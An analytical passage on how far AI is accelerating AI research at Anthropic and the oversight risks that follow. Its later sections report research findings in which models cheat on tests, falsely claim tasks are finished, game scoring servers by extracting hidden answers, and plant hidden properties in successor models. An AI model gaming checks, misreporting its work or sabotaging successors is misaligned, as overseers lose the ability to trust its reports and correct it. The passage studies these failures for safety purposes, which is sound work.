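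Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose staff have counted lines of code, estimated their own productivity and tested Claude on research tasks. In August 2026 the company also let an outside team examine its internal data.

### Lines of code

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent. Anthropic counts only lines that reached its production codebase. Its executives have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Some of the merged lines not credited to Claude came from automatic generators rather than people.

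The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merges is a better measure of speed. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 when agents worked for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The timing suggests that the agents caused the increase, and Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines. Even so, the company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

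The quality of AI-written code is hard to judge from outside. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. METR reported in March 2026, in its *Notes* series of short research updates, that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. Anthropic also found that human review of the new code had become a bottleneck.

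Thomas Kwa tried to work out what eight times the code would mean for a researcher in a July note for METR (2026). In his model, researchers divide their time between coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If c is the share of time that went on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes the coding, the uplift U is

U = [c × g^(σ−1) + (1 − c)]^(1/(σ−1))

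The exponent σ (sigma) measures how easily extra code can replace other work. In the simplest case, where σ is 1, people keep spending the same share of their time on coding, their code output is multiplied by g, and the formula reduces to U = g^c. For example, a researcher who spends a third of the time coding and now produces eight times as much code gets 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much done.

| Share of time spent coding | Uplift if useful code rose 8-fold | Uplift if it rose 4-fold | Uplift if it rose 2-fold |
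|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| One half | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With a third of the time spent coding, the eightfold increase gives an uplift close to 2 for any σ between 0.5 and 3, so the choice of σ matters little. The result depends much more on how many of the extra lines are useful. Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is plausibly above 2, though some of his colleagues disagree. An uplift of 2 would make software progress only about 1.5 times as fast in the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, where labour has an exponent of 0.55.

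### What people believe about their own productivity

In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that staff produced four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have on the same kinds of projects without any AI. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording of the question or their own biases.

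*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who did everything four times as fast without it, including meetings, thinking and writing. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from just before the Mythos announcement, also relies on judgement rather than measurement. It estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026.

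Much of the doubt about self-reports comes from a trial that METR ran in 2025, which IBM describes in *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

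The slowdown result is now out of date, since those models are far behind current ones. The gap between what the participants believed and what the study measured is still relevant, because they were experts judging work they had just finished, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study could not explain why. One participant, Quentin Anthony, suggested that it is more fun to keep pressing a button that might solve the whole problem than to do the work by hand.

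METR later ran a second trial and found that this kind of experiment had become much harder to do. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the tasks missing from the sample tended to be those where developers expected AI to help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. In a February update, METR (2026) therefore called its estimate of the gain from AI a likely lower bound, even though random assignment is normally the best protection against wishful thinking. The developers' own estimates in the first trial had overstated the gain.

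Survey estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. They said AI made them about three times as fast, but that they created only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be right. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The speed-up is tenfold, but if the chart is worth only two hours of the researcher's time, they wouldn't have built it without AI, and the gain in value is twofold.

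Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have been done, so they shouldn't be counted as four years of research saved.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR reviewed the report and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before full automation. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence,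 including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

### Tests of research skill

Tests don't rely on people's own sense of how productive they are. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing checks for correctness. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

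The comparison shows a very large improvement at one kind of research work, where the goal is fixed and the score is how fast the code runs. It does not mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast, because the possible gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic also warns against reading the figure as a real-world speed-up.

Most research is less tidy than the timing exercise. Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in its employees' coding sessions, and on the most open-ended tasks the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one session, an engineer gave Claude brief notes on an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the single setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. Because these are real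 tasks, the success rate is more relevant than the timing exercise to how much AI speeds up research. But another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

Salvaggio and others most doubt AI's ability to choose what to do next. To test this ability, Anthropic selected 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

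The 64% figure covers only moments that Anthropic picked because the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Assuming these two groups are representative of bad and good choices, Claude would have the better idea in most cases only if researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time. The improvement over five months is more informative than the 64% itself, because each model faced the same cases. It suggests that judgement is improving along with skills that are easier to score. The evidence is still thin, and these are small decisions within a project. Even in the experiment where Claude agents designed all their own studies of a safety problem, people chose the problem and how to score it.

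Anthropic's September figure, that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, covers the research as a whole. Leading a task in this sense is far more demanding than writing the code, but the figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did that 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Researchers also use Claude for much of the other 74%, which would increase the gain, but supervising Claude's share takes some of their time, which would reduce it.

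In a comment that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data and estimates that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His estimate assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the earlier ones. Anthropic's own results give some reason to doubt this, since Claude lags furthest behind people in choosing goals.

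### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which measures the progress of the models themselves. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held around fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, past gains in efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

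METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The journalist Eric Thomas illustrates this with invented numbers in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the rate has doubled. Anthropic therefore made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the old rate. This does not mean that the models became twice as capable or that each researcher got twice as much done.

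The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. In the system card it published with Haiku 5.5, Anthropic gave a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As thezvi points out, the released models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos, after which the rate of progress stayed the same. The later unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, but outsiders can't test them.

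Other reasonable ways of calculating the speedup give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the acceleration partly an illusion, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

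That judgement covers only well-specified tasks. The index favours work that is easy to check, so it could exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates have risen again recently.

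Before seeing the data, METR's staff thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on ever more computing power. Greenblatt, according to thezvi, had predicted a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Some disagreement remained within the METR team, but most who worked on the project came to believe that progress had roughly doubled. Their conclusion carries more weight than it would if they had believed it from the start.

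### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It first looked for other causes, and says it is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster. It then considered how researchers use AI and what they said in interviews, and found both consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR could not test its guess with an experiment, because there is no Anthropic without Claude to compare against.

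This consistency doesn't prove that AI caused the acceleration, because new training methods, better data and changes in how teams work could have arrived at the same time. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. A change of method can have an effect this large. Epoch AI found that reasoning models across the industry have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

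Even if the computing power used for training runs has not grown faster than before, the computing power used for experiments may have. A company could keep its training runs on the old trend while running many more experiments, and progress would speed up even if AI helped no more than before. Tadepalli's estimate, which attributes less than half of the speedup to AI, depends on the growth of research computing power in general.

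Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of AI's help. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the strongest internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

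A rough calculation supports METR's scepticism. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the rate by 72%, which in Greenblatt's formula takes a labour uplift of about 2.7. The required uplift is higher if growth in training runs supplied part of the earlier progress, because software then supplied less of it and must speed up more to produce the same increase. If training runs supplied half, the uplift would have to be about 5. An uplift of 12 would make software progress nearly four times as fast, which is more than even the upper end of METR's range would suggest if software had supplied all the earlier progress. The formula is a guess, but it shows that progress could really have doubled even if staff exaggerate a good deal.

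People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early indications that it might do so soon. AI assistance can therefore explain the measured acceleration without full recursive self-improvement.

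Whether the acceleration will continue is less certain. METR sees no bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments, but its finding covers only the next 12 months. From this it concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

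### What outsiders can check

Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts, as well as the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that even with the full evidence, its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

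Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other companies go faster would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also acknowledged that the information is commercially sensitive. His argument is reasonable for methods, but weaker for a summary of how much algorithmic efficiency has risen, which would give competitors less to copy. thezvi proposes that Congress obtain the full report, which would let someone outside the company see the evidence without making it public.

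Other parts of the process also affect how far to trust the result. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. None of this suggests that the twofold estimate is wrong. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, although he thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

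Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

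The figure of 1.97 is only just below 2, but readers could easily have taken the public wording of "not yet 2" to mean something much lower. METR made the same point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

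The two organisations also measured slightly different things. Anthropic compares its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing recent progress with progress before October 2025. AI already gave some help in that earlier period, so its total contribution could be larger than METR's comparison shows, but it could also be smaller if other causes contributed much to the later rise.

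### OpenAI, Google and the public record

METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's published evidence includes the hundredfold rise in the share of research computing power that its coding models use, which shows heavy use of AI, and the steeper fall in its models' perplexity, which shows faster progress at predicting the company's code. OpenAI has not published an outside estimate that connects the two in the way METR tried to do for Anthropic. It does have a clear target, an automated researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes it as making "strong progress" towards that goal. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned as early as December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

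Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, for an exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to know whether agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Access of this kind would also make it possible to compare research speed, but the exercise produced no estimate of how much AI accelerates Google's research.

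Industry-wide measures are a poor substitute for such estimates. According to Anthropic, the length of software task that models can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. This is a real acceleration in ability, but it has the same possible causes as the rise in Anthropic's index. Revenue is an even less direct measure of research progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the increase comes from the changing mix of companies. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth rises as Anthropic's share does, even if neither company's growth rate increases.

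Public records of discoveries offer a way to check whether AI is speeding up research without relying on companies' cooperation. In METR's *Notes* in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public time series to examine whether language models had accelerated discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Anyone can look up the date of a published vulnerability or proof, and the record doesn't depend on what the discoverer believes about AI. The series on algorithms is the most relevant to AI research. But a simple count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough, and it can rise because more people are looking. It also misses discoveries that companies keep secret, probably including many that improve their next models.

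## Why faster AI research could outrun human control

Faster AI research becomes dangerous when oversight lags behind it, which is the fourth premise of the argument from self-improvement. If research ran twice as fast and companies also found and fixed problems twice as fast, they would reach the same models sooner with the same protection. Oversight could lag because models produce more code and results than people can check, or because they pass their faults on to the models they help train. Dangerous abilities could also appear before anyone has built tests and safeguards for them.

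### More work than people can check

When human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company gave part of the job to Claude, which now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic ran this automated reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so this is a gain. But people wrote that code, and Claude may be worse at finding mistakes made by another copy of Claude, because the two could have the same blind spots.

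Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of serious faults. If a second reviewer also misses 10% but makes unrelated mistakes, only 1% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same faults, 10% still get through, however many copies the company adds.

Engineers can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but they may get no such signal when they mistakenly judge a model to be safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, build their case on this difference in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper about research on making models pursue what people intend. They call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if there is no clear standard. Capabilities research is mostly crisp, since developers can train a model, test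 it on a benchmark and adjust. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves.

Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose researchers think a new model is equally likely to be safe or to be secretly pursuing its own aims. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as probable if the model is safe. If the results are independent, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, they may provide no more evidence than a single result, which would leave the probability at about 33%.

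Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to spot in AI-written research than in human research. Copies of one model have the same training, so their errors are likely to be related. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. They cite companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5, in 29% of samples, falsely said it had finished. They accept that people can catch many of these errors fairly easily today, but they worry about later models doing work that is harder to check.

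Deliberate sabotage would be harder still to catch. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors had trouble detecting sabotage by an expert human researcher who played the part of a misaligned model and could corrupt a study at any stage, from its design to the presentation of results. Current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, although some have shown signs of covertly underperforming. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what reviewers could miss in future than of what they are missing now.

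### Faults that pass from one model to the next

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models often mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a reward meant to make ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality more playful, which happened to favour answers with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and reusing the models' outputs as training examples could strengthen it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the habit.

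Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to search for, but a tendency to cheat on tests could spread by the same route without any telltale word. Shorter gaps between models also make it more likely that the next one will start training before researchers have understood a fault in the last.

Filtering the data may not be enough. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) investigate an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misalignment can pass on the same way if the teacher and student started as the same base model. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, because a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's internal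 settings, or weights, towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. Egan and colleagues found the effect in seven new tasks.

The effect may be fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as its training, but in only 13% when it had none, compared with 9% before training. A frontier lab that trains all of a model's weights may therefore have less to fear from this route, although the experiments used small models and mostly harmless preferences.

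Egan and colleagues also propose a defence that doesn't require knowing what the hidden trait is. A developer has the teacher write several unrelated datasets and trains a separate copy of the base model on each. The trait should change every copy's weights in much the same way, while skills such as coding should change them by different amounts. The method looks for the most consistent change:

trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average change in weights)

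S measures how much the changes vary between datasets, so multiplying by its inverse gives little weight to inconsistent changes. The developer can then exaggerate the resulting change to see what the trait is, or remove it. In tests with animal preferences, removing the change suppressed the trait with almost no loss of skill. But the method assumes that the model doesn't need the trait for the tasks. That may be false for reward hacking, which raises scores on the tasks a company wants its model to learn.

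Keeping teacher-written text out of a student model's training would not be enough to prevent misalignment from transferring either. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), it transfers even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores it.

A fault can also grow when the chain starts with well-behaved models. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with models that refused 20 harmful requests. They added a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", had the model answer again, and trained it to give the same answers without the cue. The updated model then became the teacher for the next round. After repeated rounds, one model's compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31% to 97%, and another's from 26% to 94%. Performance on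 mathematics and following instructions stayed intact, so testing those skills would not have revealed the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the cue slightly changes the first few words of each answer, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that repetition amplifies the change. The increase was greater in larger models, up to the 32-billion-parameter limit of their tests. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not produce the effect, but requests that an algorithm picked for the purpose did. Any company that measured refusals after each round would easily detect the fault. The models became willing to help with harmful requests, which is very different from pursuing goals of their own. Still, nobody had trained them to comply, and the teacher's cue did not begin any round with a harmful instruction.

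Models could also pass on faults deliberately. *RSI Control* (2026) describes a test in which six AI agents trained a successor and tried to give it a hidden, unwanted property. The strongest agents, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, succeeded in about half of their runs, and the weakest in one run in seven. The agents did best when they could write or select the training data themselves. Planting a goal for the successor to act on later worked in only 20% of runs. For four of the six agents, the sabotage lowered the successor's score on its main task by less than two points, so a good score was not a reliable sign that nobody had tampered with the successor.

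These results measure ability and provide little evidence about whether a model would do such a thing unprompted. The AI Security Institute tests for that separately. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models play research assistants inside an AI company, and graders look for sabotage of safety work. Other versions of the task replace the safety research with ordinary work, such as improving a model's mathematical ability, to test whether the purpose of the research changes the tested model's behaviour.

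Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent but less understood. Whether it does depends on how a fault's frequency changes from one generation of models to the next. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000 and its frequency doubles with each generation, it appears in about one in ten after ten generations. If correction halves its frequency each time, it becomes about a thousand times rarer. Nobody has published a measurement of this change for a frontier lab's full training process, which includes deliberate attempts to remove faults. The experiments show that some kinds of training can make faults more common from one generation to the next, but not that the full process does.

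### Abilities that arrive before their tests

Tests of AI models quickly become too easy to measure further progress. According to Anthropic, models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, scores rose from about 20% to a similar level in fifteen months. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

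Faster AI research leaves safety testing further behind, even if the people who write tests work as quickly as before. Suppose a new test and its safeguard take six months to build. If models improve twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, they will make what used to be a year's progress before the safeguard is ready. Researchers also can't write tests in advance for problems that are new, or that were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study.

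The company that builds a model is usually the first to use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies use their best systems, before public release, to develop the next ones. Internal systems may also run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. A dangerous ability could therefore affect AI research before outsiders know it exists. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers loss of human control, but companies may be able to classify internal use as exempt research.

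In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research wrote that governance of companies' internal use of their own AI models appeared to be absent. It also examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include such use. Regulators may therefore be able to act under some existing rules if they read them that way.

One benefit of internal use is that staff can find faults before a model reaches millions of people, as OpenAI's employees did when they noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5. This protects the public from a bad release, but it protects less against a model that is already helping to build its successor.

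### Anthropic's automated safety researchers

The obvious reply to all three worries is that AI can do safety research too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment published in April 2026, on the problem of training and supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. People will face this problem if models become more capable than they are. The researchers used a small model as a stand-in for people and asked how well it could teach a model about eight times its size.

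The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A student that simply copies its weak teacher also copies the teacher's mistakes. A better method gets the student to use what it already knows. The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

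Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours combined across agents. Each had an isolated workspace, a server that scored its attempts, and a forum for sharing findings. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on each other's code. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and the effort cost about $18,000.

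The comparison favors the agents because the two researchers only tuned known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked. With unlimited feedback, a method can become tailored to the test as well as the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results on new kinds of task, which are a better guide. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

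The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need either model's judgement. Some extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

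The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved performance by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the original report it had a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's knowledge was too crude, and they tested only one idea. The failure is therefore weak evidence that such methods can't work at scale, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

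Optimists can point out that the agents did months of human work in days, for $22 an hour each. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing good tests of them. If the agents found a reliable way for weak supervisors to train strong models, researchers could also use it to train agents on fuzzier problems. Pessimists can point to the cheating and the failed transfer. They can add that Anthropic says it chose this problem because it has a single, objective score.

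A deeper problem is that calculating the PGR requires the correct answers. The researchers had them because both models were small and the tasks were familiar. People supervising a model that knows more than they do won't have those answers. They could still use a method that agents had discovered on easier problems, but they would have to trust that it also worked on harder ones.

### What happens with more realistic safety problems

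A follow-up in August tested problems closer to the ones companies face. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and flattering users by agreeing with them. The agents trained small open models, trying to improve several benchmarks at once without damaging their general abilities. For every fault, the agents' best method also improved a benchmark they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, a better result than the April method achieved in production.

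The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. As in April, the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts.

The most relevant test for recursive self-improvement had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, and with about 2,400 examples, it brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the released model. This is the best evidence so far that one generation of AI could help align the next. But Sonnet 5 was only two points behind the stronger model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap equivalent to about 1.4 times as much training compute. The test also covered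 only the ten known faults, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The agents cheated less visibly than in April. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and in most of these the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. There will be less reason for that optimism if newer models do more without writing their reasoning down, as Pachocki reports at OpenAI.

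### What the replies assume

These experiments make it hard to argue that automation will speed up only capability research. Whether it speeds up safety research equally depends on how much of each kind of work AI can do without human judgement. Suppose AI could instantly do 90% of capability research but only 60% of safety research, because people had to check the rest. By Amdahl's law, capability research could go up to ten times faster, and safety research only up to two and a half times faster. A company could choose to narrow that gap by moving people and computing power to safety research.

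Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, even if it keeps improving. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train and could be scored on a benchmark. But more serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and may be too rare to measure easily.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make fuzzy work easier to check. Researchers could train agents on problems with known answers, but they would need a way to confirm that the skill carries over to fuzzy work. They could also split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. But some of the smaller judgements would still be fuzzy, and someone would have to combine them without counting related evidence twice.

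A plan in which each model certifies the next also has to work repeatedly. If each certification had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right would be only about 60%. People could improve the checks and correct some mistakes before they mattered, but faster research would leave them less time between certifications to do so.

Another reply is that people still choose the directions. In April, giving each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point produced much better results than letting them choose for themselves, because they otherwise settled on similar ideas. In August, Chen and colleagues found no measurable difference in results between 30 runs that began with a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own. If that pattern holds, companies that want better results will have less reason to keep people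 in this role. Even if people do keep choosing the questions, that doesn't verify the answers. Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role at a later stage of automation to that of a funding body, which decides what to support and reads the reports that come back.

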